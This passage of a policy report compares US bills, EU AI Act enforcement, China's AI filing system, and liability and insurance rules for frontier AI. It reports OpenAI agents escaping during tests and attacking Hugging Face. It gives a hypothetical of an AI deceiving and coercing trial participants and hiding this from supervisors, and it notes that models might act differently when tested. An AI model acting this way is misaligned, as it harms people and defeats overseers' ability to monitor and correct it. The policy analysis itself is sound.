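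A spokesperson said the draft turned the proposals Anthropic had been making publicly since June into legislative text. Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, explained that Anthropic wrote the draft because congressional offices wanted to see its ideas as legislation (reproduced in Mowshowitz 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). Cimino wrote that the draft didn't include everything Anthropic would like to see in law, partly because some of the ideas were so new. He also called the wording on state laws "not precise enough" and promised to revise it.

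Mowshowitz accepts that a company will offer Congress less than its ideal bill, but he objects to how weak Anthropic's opening proposal was. Legislators tend to bargain from the text in front of them, so a safety-minded company that opens with a weak bill makes it harder for anyone else to ask for more.

### A model with a 10% chance of catastrophe

Suppose evaluators estimate a 10% chance that a new hosted model would enable a catastrophic attack, and everyone accepts that estimate. The model would probably not enable one, and the proposals differ considerably over what should happen to it.

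Under the MONITOR Act, the developer would need an official to approve the release with that estimate on file, and few officials would. The developer would have to improve its safeguards until the estimate was low enough, and somebody would have to decide what level that was.

The outcome under SAFE would depend on how the government wrote its standards. A standard that tolerated no more than a 1% chance would keep the model off the market. If the standards dealt with procedure, such as how long a company must test, the model might meet them all, and the Secretary would then decide.

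The July FRONTIER Act would apply two different tests. The evaluator would ask whether the safeguards were good enough for the model's anticipated benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. If a new model adds $10 million of value a day, the invented figure used earlier, and people use it for 300 days, the benefit is $3 billion.

| Damage from the attack | Expected damage at 10% | Benefit over 300 days | Do the benefits outweigh the risk? |
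|---|---|---|---|
| $2 billion | $200 million | $3 billion | Yes |
| $30 billion | $3 billion | $3 billion | Break-even |
| $100 billion | $10 billion | $3 billion | No |

So an evaluator could accept the safeguards on a model with a 10% chance of causing a $2 billion disaster. To issue an emergency order, though, the Secretary would have to find an imminent catastrophic risk, and the definition of that risk involves no such comparison. A 10% chance of that much damage looks like a material risk. If "imminent" has the broad meaning the definition suggests, the evaluator might have to approve the safeguards and refer the model to the Secretary in the same week.

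Under Anthropic's draft, the judge would first have to decide whether a 10% chance of an attack was imminent. The company's lawyer would point out that an attack probably won't happen. The department's lawyer would answer that the legal test is about risk, and that the risk already exists. The judge would then consider the cost of an order. On the same invented figures, keeping the model off the market for 90 days would cost $900 million. If the developer could remove the danger in that time, the order would prevent $200 million of expected damage from the smaller attack, which is less than the order would cost, and $10 billion from the largest. Calvin objects that the draft requires the judge to consider the $900 million but doesn't mention the $10 billion.

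These examples suggest that what has to be proved can matter more than who has to prove it. If the government must show that a catastrophe is more likely than not, it will lose when the chance is 10%, or even 49%. If it must show a material risk, a credible estimate of 10% is probably enough, even though the government still bears the burden of proof. A statute could avoid years of argument by stating that a risk well below 50% can count as material.

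The burden of proof matters most when experts disagree, as they usually will. Suppose one team puts a model's risk at 10% and another, equally respected, at 0.1%. With today's tests, neither could easily prove the other wrong. Under a licence, this disagreement would tend to keep the model off the market because the developer couldn't show that it was safe, but under the July FRONTIER Act or Anthropic's draft, the model would tend to go on sale.

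Which of these mistakes is worse depends on the size of the attack. For a possible $100 billion disaster, even the lower estimate implies $100 million of expected damage, equal to the value of ten days' use of the model. A short delay to find out which team is right would cost little, but refusing release until somebody proved the model safe could cost far more.

### Whether states may go further

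A federal power to block releases could come with preemption, the overriding of state law by federal law. The June discussion draft would have overridden state laws on the development of AI models for three years. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, judged the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good because of its preemption clause.

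The July FRONTIER Act narrowed the clause to three subjects: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and verification, and incident reporting. It did not affect general laws, laws protecting minors, or rules about how people use AI. The change won over some critics. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, which works on AI auditing, called the new bill the strongest safety proposal to date, despite having had doubts about the June draft.

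The July clause would have overridden the main duties in the California, New York and Illinois laws, which Trahan's summary names as the clause's targets. It would probably also have overridden the provision for resident evaluators in California's AB 1. That bill's emergency orders might have survived, because the power to suspend a model isn't among the three listed subjects. Anthropic's draft would override that power as well, by stopping state legislatures and courts from suspending a model on catastrophic-risk grounds.

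The sponsors argued for preemption on the grounds that developers need one set of rules. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, quotes Representative Scott Peters, a California Democrat, welcoming uniform standards in place of "a fifty-state patchwork". So far the patchwork consists of three laws that largely copy one another, so the complaint is somewhat premature. It would be much stronger if several states sent their own evaluators into the same laboratory, or if one state ordered a company to withdraw a model that federal officials had just cleared.

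Preemption is most dangerous when the federal law can't adapt as the technology changes. The July bill lets officials raise the computing threshold that defines a frontier model, but not lower it. As training becomes more efficient, developers may be able to build dangerous models below the threshold, and Congress would have to pass a new law to cover them. AB 1, by contrast, would lower California's threshold. Discussing Anthropic's draft, Purser similarly argued that if Congress is going to override state safety laws, it should at least create a federal system that can evolve.

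None of the three bills now before Congress would override stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues call this a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable. Jacobs described SAFE as a minimum standard that states could add to. A developer that sells nationwide would then have to satisfy both the Commerce Department and the strictest state, currently California.

### The prospects in Congress

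No proposal to let the government block a release has become law. The US House of Representatives sent the July FRONTIER Act to two committees, and Obernolte hasn't formally joined the revised version, although Trahan says they are still talking. Any bill that hasn't passed by early January will lapse with the current Congress and have to be reintroduced. Hashim and colleagues expect Democrats to take control of Congress then, which should help the Democratic sponsors Schiff, Trahan, Jacobs and Beyer. Their bills would still need the president's signature, or enough Republican votes to override a veto.

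The most promising effort in the Senate involved the Republican leadership. In *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, Stan (2026) cited a Reuters report of talks in September between Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee Chairman Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Their bill would require developers to design models with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block certain unsafe models, a company could challenge the decision in federal court, and federal law would override state AI laws.

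The senators hadn't settled how much power the government would have, and they disagreed over who should run the tests. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts. Cruz said the talks were about biological and nuclear threats. He had already cancelled one committee session on AI before the August recess to concentrate on child safety. The talks have since stalled. Cruz also blocked a separate bill that would have created a safety board with 45 days' access to models.

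Lawmakers who can't agree on tests might find it easier to agree on a power to shut models down. The AI Kill Switch Act, from the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, would let the Department of Homeland Security order leading companies to shut down or slow models that the government considers too dangerous. It would also make those companies build the technical means to do so, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). That requirement would be useful whichever bill passed, because an emergency order achieves little if the company needs a week to work out how to obey it.

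## Market entry rules in the European Union and China

The European Commission, the EU's executive, has had the power to block a release since August 2026, while Congress is debating whether to give US officials that power. The European rules leave the release date of a frontier model to its developer. In China, developers don't have that freedom because officials have reviewed chatbots before their public launch since 2023, though the reviews mostly test whether a chatbot will write something illegal or politically unwelcome.

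The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, regulates models separately from the products built on them. A company that releases a frontier model has duties as the developer of a general-purpose model. If a company uses the same model to build and sell a tool for ranking job applicants, that tool is a "high-risk system" and has to meet different rules.

### High-risk systems and who checks them

The EU's AI Act classifies a system as high-risk by its use, however simple the software is. The high-risk categories are uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, education, biometrics, migration and access to essential services, and AI in products that the EU already regulates, such as medical devices and lifts. Before selling a high-risk system, the maker must complete a conformity assessment to establish that the system meets the Act's requirements for data quality, human oversight, accuracy, security and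 similar matters.

For most of the listed uses, the maker does this alone. It checks its own documents and quality controls, signs a declaration, adds the CE mark that also appears on European toys, registers the system in an EU database and starts selling. This is close to the American system for cars. An outside organization, called a notified body, has to take part in two situations:

- **Some biometric systems.** The maker may do the assessment alone only if it has fully applied official European standards. If the standards don't exist yet, or it has followed only some of them, it needs a notified body.
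- **Regulated products.** The AI check becomes part of the product's usual assessment. Software that diagnoses disease usually needs a notified body, because the law on medical devices already requires one.

A maker can't lawfully sell its product without a certificate, which a notified body can refuse to issue. This part of the Act therefore works like licensing, although the maker chooses and pays the notified body, as factories in Gujarat once did with their auditors. National authorities do vet these bodies and can withdraw their approval if they are careless.

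None of this applies yet. The rules for the listed uses were due to start on 2 August 2026, but a package of amendments called the AI Omnibus came into force on 27 July and delayed them, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* notes that the Commission's proposal, published in November 2025, made the delay depend on whether technical standards were ready. The final dates are fixed, so makers of biometric systems will have to find a notified body if the standards for those systems are late.

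The delay also gives companies a reason to sell early. A system on the market before the deadline is generally exempt from the new rules until its maker significantly changes the design. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* notes that the amendments clarified this grace period. The Commission explained when it proposed them that selling one unit before the deadline also exempts later units of the same type and model. A hiring tool first sold in November 2027 could therefore avoid an assessment it would have needed a few weeks later.

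### General-purpose models need no approval

A frontier model doesn't go through a conformity assessment. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it. That threshold is a tenth of California's current one and the same as the one in AB 1. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will, so officials may hear about a model that is still in training. The developer doesn't need approval and doesn't have to wait for a reply.

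The developer must then evaluate the model, including by attacking its safeguards, and assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists the risks, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The developer must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Developers of open-source models are exempt from some of the Act's paperwork but not from these duties.

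### The code of practice

The Act describes the duties in a few lines. Most of the detail is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The last applies only to models with systemic risk.

Signing the code is voluntary, as Tech Policy Press' *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators* points out, and Meta refused in 2025. Most of the relevant developers have signed, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. The duties behind the code are still law, so a company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it meets them.

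The Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, receives the following from developers who signed:

| What the AI Office receives | When |
|---|---|
| Notification that a model will cross the threshold, which the Act itself requires | Within two weeks of the developer knowing |
| The full safety framework | Within five business days of the developer adopting it, which must happen at least two weeks before release |
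| A report on the model's risks and safeguards | By the time of release, or up to 15 business days later if the AI Office accepts that the developer is acting in good faith and has an interim report |
| An updated report | Normally every six months, for a company's most capable models |
| A first report of a serious incident | Two to 15 days after the developer learns of it, depending on the harm |

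Under the code, a developer may release a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable, a rule that both California and New York dropped. The developer sets its own criteria, but it has to define measurable levels of risk, leave a margin for error and explain to the AI Office why the model meets the criteria. Under SB 53, it could simply promise that senior executives will weigh the risks against the benefits.

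For each model, the developer must report, along with scores, at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from every relevant evaluation. An official can then notice, for example, that a test of biological knowledge consisted of easy questions. The developer must also bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough or the developer has searched and found nobody qualified. The second exception could be important because qualified evaluators are scarce.

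Officials get the framework and the report without redactions. The public may see only a summary, and only where publishing one would help to assess or reduce the risks. In California, by contrast, the public gets a redacted document, and the state doesn't automatically get a fuller one.

The code's weak point is timing, because a developer can send its report on launch day, when it is too late for an official to object before people start using the model. If the developer sends an interim report, the full version may arrive three weeks after that. The AI Office can ask questions earlier, because it knows about the model and has read the framework, but the code does not require the developer to wait while it does.

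The EU's incident reporting rules are much broader than California's. A serious cybersecurity breach involving the model counts even if nobody is hurt, and the developer has five days to report it. Euractiv reported that OpenAI notified the EU under the AI Act about the attack on Hugging Face. California considered the same incident below its reporting threshold.

### Powers the Commission has barely used

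The duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission couldn't enforce them for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, get access to a model and test it, and require a developer to reduce risks. It can also "request", in the Act's wording, that the developer restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and it can fine a developer that ignores the request.

The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. For a developer with €20 billion in sales, that would be €600 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California. The Commission can fine a company just for refusing to answer a request for information, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. A company can challenge the Commission's decisions in the EU's courts, and people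 harmed by a defective product can separately sue under the EU's product liability directive.

The AI Office prefers to start by talking with the developer about how it handles risk, in what the European Commission calls "technical compliance dialogues". It uses its formal powers when talking isn't enough. As with AISI's voluntary tests, engineers may be more open in these talks, but a developer can also prolong them to delay an expensive fix while the model stays on sale.

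The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI developers. On 11 September, a journalist asked what the Commission could do about the incidents involving OpenAI's agents. Its spokesman replied that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

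In October the AI Office sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about their summer incidents. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but officials judged them insufficient. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes further questions about how many incidents there had been, how the companies had changed their practices, and whether new models were becoming harder to monitor. In early December the Commission was still assessing the replies. Formal investigations could open that month or in January, according to a Bloomberg story based on anonymous sources and cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission had not fined either company or restricted its models over the incidents.

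An investigation would have to settle whether the Act covers the incidents, because it exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, and the agents escaped during tests. Lawyers cited by Constantin think the exemption applies. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The Commission might also argue that the exemption doesn't extend to testing in real-world conditions. That argument seems weaker because, although the agents attacked real organizations, nobody had planned to test them there. If the lawyers are right, the Commission can recall a model that behaves badly after release but can do much less, under this Act, about one that attacks somebody before release.

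Staffing is another limit. The unit that evaluates models has 36 people, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). In a report cited by Lawfare, the think tank Pour Demain recommends at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The AI Office can also draw on a panel of 60 independent experts, but they advise officials and don't replace full-time testers.

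Pour Demain and other groups complained in an open letter, which Uuk summarizes, that the Act's most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations. They want the EU to verify claims about computing power and test results. This seems the right priority, because a power to recall a model is of little use if officials can't tell which model to recall, and 36 people can repeat a few important tests but can't check everything developers send them.

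The Commission can act more freely when the harm is already visible. In January 2026 it opened a formal investigation into the social network X under the Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms, after sexualized images made with X's Grok tool appeared there (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). The AI Omnibus has since banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit images of people without their consent, effective 2 December 2026.

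### Why some products reach Europe late

Europeans have waited months for some AI products, and critics of regulation often cite this as a cost of the EU's rules. In the best-known cases, though, the stated obstacle was usually a law on privacy or competition:

- **Google's Bard.** The company left the EU out when it opened this chatbot to 180 countries and territories in May 2023. Ireland's data protection regulator said it hadn't received enough information about privacy. Bard arrived in the EU that July.
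- **Apple Intelligence.** In June 2024 Apple said it would hold back this set of AI features because of the Digital Markets Act, which requires large platforms to work with competitors' products. The features reached EU iPhones in spring 2025.
- **Meta's Llama.** In July 2024 Meta withheld models that could handle images as well as text, and blamed the unpredictability of European regulation. Axios reported that the difficulty was over using Europeans' data for training, rather than the AI Act.

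All three decisions came before August 2025, when the duties for general-purpose models began, so those duties can't have caused the delays directly. A company also has an interest in blaming a law it wants weakened. In June 2026, an American order caused Europeans to lose access to Fable for 18 days.

The AI Act still burdens developers. One that hasn't finished its risk report has a good reason to launch elsewhere first, and the report adds to the work that privacy and competition rules already require. If a hospital gets a better model six months late, the delay does the same harm whichever law caused it. But the safety rules for frontier models are unlikely to cause delays that long, since they don't require developers to wait for official approval.

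### How China's filing system works

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect in August 2023. They require a security assessment and a filing for public services with "social mobilisation capabilities or public opinion attributes" (translation from Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services*). The phrase is broad enough to cover most chatbots that anyone can sign up for.

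"Filing" is in practice closer to licensing than to sending in a form. The company tests its service, or hires somebody to do so, and submits the results, its test questions and its list of blocked keywords to the local office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Local officials review the application and try out the service before passing the application to the national regulator. If the regulator is satisfied, the service gets a filing number and can launch.

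Filing in Beijing took four months on average until the city began giving companies one-to-one guidance, which cut the average to two months, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). Two months is still a substantial part of the time a model stays competitive, and about four times as long as GPT-5.6's limited preview.

The Cyberspace Administration of China (2026) announced in November that 1,245 services had completed the filing by 31 October, 133 of them in the previous two months. The total at the end of 2025 was 748, including 446 filed that year, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). Officials therefore cleared 497 services in the first ten months of 2026, more than in all of 2025. The announcements leave out refusals and companies that gave up, so they don't show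 how hard the review is to pass.

Several kinds of release avoid the full procedure:

- A company can develop and use a model internally, or serve only customers abroad, without filing.
- An app that simply calls a filed model only has to register with the local regulator. By the end of October, 955 had done so.
- The duty falls on whoever offers a service to the public, so publishing a model's weights doesn't by itself trigger it.

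It is less clear how often a filed service has to return to the regulator. In September and October, the regulator recorded a change to only one service's filing. Companies update their models far more often than that, which suggests most updates don't appear in the national record. Some changes do need clearance. In November, Apple completed a filing to extend Apple Intelligence to tablets and laptops in China, according to a headline from Yicai (2026).

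Chinese officials can have a service suspended if it launches without a filing, and they also police the market after launch. The first phase of a 2026 campaign against AI misuse dealt with more than 14,000 products that broke the rules, according to the law firm Merits & Tree (2026). That is more than ten times the number of filed services, so prior review has not removed the need for later enforcement.

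### A test of content more than catastrophe

A technical document that China's cybersecurity standards committee issued in 2024 shows what the assessment looks for. A national standard with a similar approach replaced it in November 2025. The 2024 document lists 31 risks in five groups:

- content that violates "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the government;
- discrimination;
- commercial wrongdoing;
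- violations of other people's rights, including privacy;
- answers that are too unreliable for sensitive uses such as medical advice.

The company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions that covers all 31. It tests the service on at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. It also prepares 500 questions that the service should refuse and 500 that it should answer. The service must refuse at least 95% of the first set and may refuse at most 5% of the second. The second set includes questions about Chinese politics, history and culture. A company therefore can't pass with a chatbot that refuses everything or avoids every question about China.

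These pass marks make some sense for content. A service can pass with 100 unacceptable answers out of 1,000, and if those answers are merely rude or biased, officials can deal with complaints later. The same marks would be far too low for catastrophic risk. A model could pass after answering 25 of the 500 questions it should refuse, and one accurate answer about making a pathogen might be enough to do enormous harm.

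The 2024 document tells companies to pay attention to catastrophic risks, including models that might deceive people or copy themselves, and models that someone could use to write malware or make biological or chemical weapons. But it sets no test for these risks, and none of the 31 risks it lists is specifically about them. China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which officials updated in September 2025, discusses such dangers at greater length, but it is guidance, and following it isn't a condition of filing.

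A model that could help a novice make a nerve agent might spend two months in China's review because of its answers about Chinese history, then launch without anyone having tested its ability to help make chemical weapons. The review could catch the danger by accident, for example if its keyword list blocks the names of certain chemicals.

China would find it easier than most countries to add a proper safety test. It already has officials who examine models before launch and companies that are used to waiting for them, whereas the United States would have to create both. But China would need very different evaluators, because someone who is good at spotting banned slogans won't necessarily know whether a synthesis route works.

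### Who has to wait, and for whom

| | EU high-risk system, from December 2027 or August 2028 | EU model with systemic risk | Chinese public AI service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who judges compliance | Usually the maker, sometimes a notified body | The developer at first, then the Commission | The Cyberspace Administration |
| What happens to a developer who fails | No lawful sale, and fines or withdrawal if it sells anyway | A fine of up to 3% of turnover, or an order to restrict, withdraw or recall | No lawful launch, and suspension if it launches anyway |
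| Sale in the meantime | No, until the assessment is complete | Yes | No |

The EU sets stricter rules before sale for a tool that ranks job applicants than for the frontier model inside it. This is because a hiring tool has a stated purpose, so its maker can check it against a list of requirements, whereas nobody has a comparable list for a model that can do almost anything. But a hiring tool can do much less harm at worst than a frontier model, and the tool's maker can withdraw it.

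The Commission could reduce the mismatch without introducing a licence. The code already requires a developer to adopt its safety framework at least two weeks before a release. If the report on the model's risks were due at the same time, officials could read it and object before the release, and the developer could launch on schedule if they had no objection. The change would help only if the AI Office had enough evaluators to read the reports in time.

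## How liability changes a developer's decision to release

A developer that expects to pay for the harm its model causes has a reason to take precautions. It also has a reason not to release the model if it expects the damages to exceed the profit.

### Negligence and strict liability

*Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2005) describes two basic rules. Under strict liability, a company pays for any harm it causes, however careful it was. Under negligence, it pays only if it took less care than the court thinks it should have. Courts mostly use negligence and keep strict liability mainly for especially dangerous activities, such as using explosives.

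The best-known test of negligence comes from a 1947 American case about a barge that sank in New York Harbor. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that an owner who takes no precautions is negligent if the burden of taking them (B) is less than the probability of an accident (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L). Most precautions only reduce a risk, so economists apply the Hand formula to the reduction. Under their version, a company is negligent if it omits a precaution that costs less than the expected harm it would prevent.

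A court applying strict liability has to measure only the harm. Under negligence, it also has to decide which precautions were worth taking, and experts often disagree about that for frontier models. Law professor Gabriel Weil argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) that negligence requires only well-established safety practices, so it gives a developer little reason to invent better ones. Under strict liability, any invention that prevents harm saves the developer money.

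### A release worth $2 billion

Suppose a release would earn $2 billion and carry a 1% chance of causing $100 billion in harm. A $200 million precaution, such as another month of work on the safeguards, would cut the chance to 0.2%. Expected harm would fall from $1 billion to $200 million. That reduction is four times the cost of the precaution, so a developer that skipped it would be negligent under the Hand formula.

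Under strict liability, the developer's choice depends on how much it could pay:

| The developer can pay | Expected profit without the precaution | Expected profit with it | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| All $100 billion | $2bn − $1bn = $1bn | $2bn − $0.2bn − $0.2bn = $1.6bn | Takes it |
| Only $10 billion | $2bn − $0.1bn = $1.9bn | $2bn − $0.2bn − $0.02bn = $1.78bn | Skips it |

A bankrupt company can't pay more than it has, so the poorer developer treats a $100 billion disaster as a $10 billion one. The precaution would save it only $80 million in expected damages, and would be worth its cost only to a developer that could pay at least $25 billion. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem.

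When a company can't pay damages in full, a negligence rule works slightly better. A developer that takes the precaution owes nothing if the disaster happens anyway, so the precaution eliminates its entire expected liability and is worth the cost to a developer that can pay at least $20 billion.

But negligence handles the decision to release less well. Suppose the same release would earn only $300 million. Even with the precaution, the total cost is $400 million, half of it expected harm to other people, so the release isn't worth making. Under strict liability, a developer that could pay in full would expect to lose $100 million and would not release the model. Under negligence, it would take the precaution and release the model for a $100 million profit, because the public would bear the remaining risk. A developer with only $10 billion would release it under either rule, without the precaution.

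These calculations count only the developer's earnings as the model's value. If users gain far more than they pay, strict liability could stop releases that would do more good than harm. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung raise a similar worry about innovation. Weil replies that governments should subsidize the benefits instead of excusing developers from paying for harm. That could work for medical research, but the gains from a general-purpose model are spread so widely that officials would struggle to set the right subsidy.

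### When a developer might escape a lawsuit

A developer with plenty of money may still skip a precaution if it expects never to pay damages. Suppose it could cover the full $100 billion but has only a 20% chance of losing in court if the disaster happens. Its expected profit is $1.8 billion without the precaution and $1.76 billion with it, so it skips the precaution.

A court could restore the incentive by raising the damages. If the probability of having to pay is q, the court awards the harm divided by q. *Deterrence and Damages* calls this the "multiplier principle" and gives an example in which a 25% chance of punishment requires a penalty of four times the harm. At 20%, the multiplier is five, and the developer's expected bill returns to $1 billion without the precaution and $200 million with it.

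The award would be $500 billion, which the developer couldn't pay. The multiplier corrects for the chance that a developer escapes liability, but it makes the judgment-proof problem worse, so it is useful mainly for smaller harms. A developer that causes $10 million of damage can probably afford to pay $50 million.

Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Punitive Damages*, argue that courts should ordinarily award damages greater than the harm only if the injurer had a significant chance of escaping liability. On this view, a developer that hid the records of an incident should pay extra, but one whose model failed publicly should not. American law puts more weight on how reprehensible the conduct was.

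A developer is certain to escape liability for some harms, because courts traditionally hold a defendant liable only if it more likely than not caused the loss. If a model made fraud 20% more common, 100 of every 120 frauds would have happened anyway. The chance that the model caused any particular fraud would be about 17%, so every victim would lose in court. A damages multiplier wouldn't help, because no damages would be awarded.

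Shavell describes an alternative, proportional liability, under which the developer would pay 17% of each victim's loss. Its total payments would equal the harm it caused. Somebody would still have to trace the rise in fraud to the model, which could be as hard as it was with Vioxx.

### Liability or regulation

Shavell's 1984 test for choosing between liability and regulation has four factors. For frontier AI, the answers depend heavily on the kind of harm:

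| Factor | Ordinary harm, such as bad financial advice | Catastrophe, such as an engineered epidemic |
|---|---|---|
| Who knows more about the risk | The developer | The developer about the model, the government about weapons and secret threats |
| Whether the developer could pay | Usually | Probably not |
| Whether it might escape a lawsuit | Less likely if the victim is a customer with records | Likely if nobody can trace the attack to a model |
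| Administrative cost | High if there are many small claims | None in court until the disaster happens, but regulators need staff from the start |

Developers know what their precautions cost and how their models work, while a regulator has to find out. This favours liability over regulation, and for ordinary harms the other factors mostly do too. Customers can protect themselves to some extent by paying less for a product they know to be risky, or by no longer using it. Victims of an epidemic may not have these options, since they may never have heard of the developer.

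Shavell's 2008 dictionary entry, *Liability for Accidents*, cites estimates that the legal and other costs of liability come to a dollar or more for each dollar that victims receive. Liability still has a cost advantage over regulation, because nobody incurs those costs until harm occurs. The advantage is smaller for frontier AI than for restaurants or cars, since a regulator would have only a handful of developers to check.

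So the test favours liability for ordinary harms and some control before release for catastrophes. The same model can cause both, which is a good reason to use both tools. Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, reached a similar conclusion in general terms. Regulators know too little to set the right level of care, and injurers who might escape liability or go bankrupt take too little care, so using liability and regulation together usually works better than using either alone.

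### Weil's plan to charge for near misses

Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI lies in disasters too large for anyone to compensate. He proposes extending liability to these disasters by making developers pay for the risk earlier, when a smaller accident reveals it.

In Weil's example, an AI system runs a clinical trial of a risky drug. It can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred participants suffer $100,000 of harm each, or $10 million in total. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, which is an expected cost of $2 billion. Each participant therefore receives $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000.

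Even this award may be too small. If the 0.2% risk covers the whole deployment, and such deployments have only a one-in-ten chance of leading to a lawsuit like this, the developer would pay $200 million on average for $2 billion in expected harm. Full deterrence would take a $20 billion award, which might bankrupt the developer.

The proposal also faces legal obstacles. American courts usually require malice or recklessness before they award punitive damages, and they resist awards that are a large multiple of the victims' losses. Here the multiple is 200. Weil admits both problems but points out that state courts or legislatures could drop the malice requirement, and that some precedents allow high multiples. The limit on multiples is the more serious obstacle because it comes from the Constitution's guarantee of due process, and a legislature can't repeal it.

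Critics also doubt that a jury can set damages for a catastrophe that never happened. Weil replies that every policy for reducing AI risk depends, at least implicitly, on an estimate of that risk, and that the jury has the advantage of knowing how the system failed. That is true, but a regulator can respond to a vague estimate by ordering more tests, while a jury has to settle on a dollar amount.

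*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) objects that the awards would send developers an "oblique and noisy signal". An engineer can't tell which safeguard to build from the possibility of a huge verdict years away. The paper also warns that accidents which reliably indicate a larger danger may be hard to find.

Weil accepts that his plan fails if catastrophes come without warning, or if developers learn to prevent small accidents without reducing the risk of large ones, but he sees no strong reason to expect either. The incidents of 2026 support him on the first. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the damage was small enough to compensate, and the way it happened suggested that a worse accident was possible. His view of the second is more doubtful, because a model that can recognize a test might also behave well when the stakes are low and badly when they are high.

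### Making developers buy insurance

Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance, with more cover for more dangerous models. He was still proposing this in February 2026, according to Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026).

Insurance could solve the judgment-proof problem in the $2 billion example. Suppose the law requires the developer with $10 billion to buy $100 billion of cover. Ignoring the insurer's own costs and profit, a fair premium is $1 billion without the precaution and $200 million with it. The developer's expected profit is then $1 billion without the precaution and $1.6 billion with it, the same as if it could pay for the whole disaster itself, so it takes the precaution.

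This works only if the insurer can see whether the developer took the precaution. If it can't, it has to charge the same premium either way, and the developer saves $200 million by skipping the precaution. The public is then less protected than it would be without insurance, because the developer no longer has its own $10 billion at stake. An insurer therefore needs the same access and testing skill as a regulator.

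Compulsory insurance would also limit the freedom to release. Under Weil's plan, a developer couldn't deploy its model unless it could find affordable cover or raise enough capital to insure itself, so an underwriter would in effect issue the licence. Unlike an official, the underwriter would lose money by refusing a good model as well as by accepting a bad one. But it might still accept a bad one to win business from a rival.

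In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) examines when insurers reduce harm and when they increase it. American car insurers, for example, jointly fund an institute that develops safety technology and rates how well cars protect people in crashes. Other insurers have underpriced risks to gain market share, or encouraged customers to comply superficially and hide information. Trout's evidence that compulsory cover can help includes a 2019 study of oil and gas drilling by the economist Judson Boomhower.

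For frontier AI, Trout recommends a single specialized insurer that would cover a few major developers for catastrophes only. Ideally, its customers would own it. Developers couldn't use a "pure captive", an insurer owned by the company it insures, because the developer would still bear the risk. Trout works for an AI insurance company that could benefit from demand for such cover, though the company didn't fund the research. A single insurer would have less reason to lower its prices and safety requirements, but a developer it rejected would have no other insurer to turn to. The insurer would therefore need deadlines and an appeals process as much as a government licensing office would.

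### The nuclear precedent

The United States already requires insurance against one kind of catastrophe, nuclear accidents. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limits what reactor operators can owe for an accident and requires them to insure up to that limit. Operators carry about $500 million of private insurance for each large reactor. If an accident costs more, all reactor operators contribute up to roughly $160 million per reactor, which brings the total to about $16 billion. Congress would decide how to compensate victims for anything above that.

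*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), an earlier paper by Trout, proposes a similar scheme for AI. Developers alone would be strictly liable for catastrophes, up to a cap. The cap would make the risk insurable, and Trout argues that it needn't weaken deterrence much, since insolvency already limits what a company can pay.

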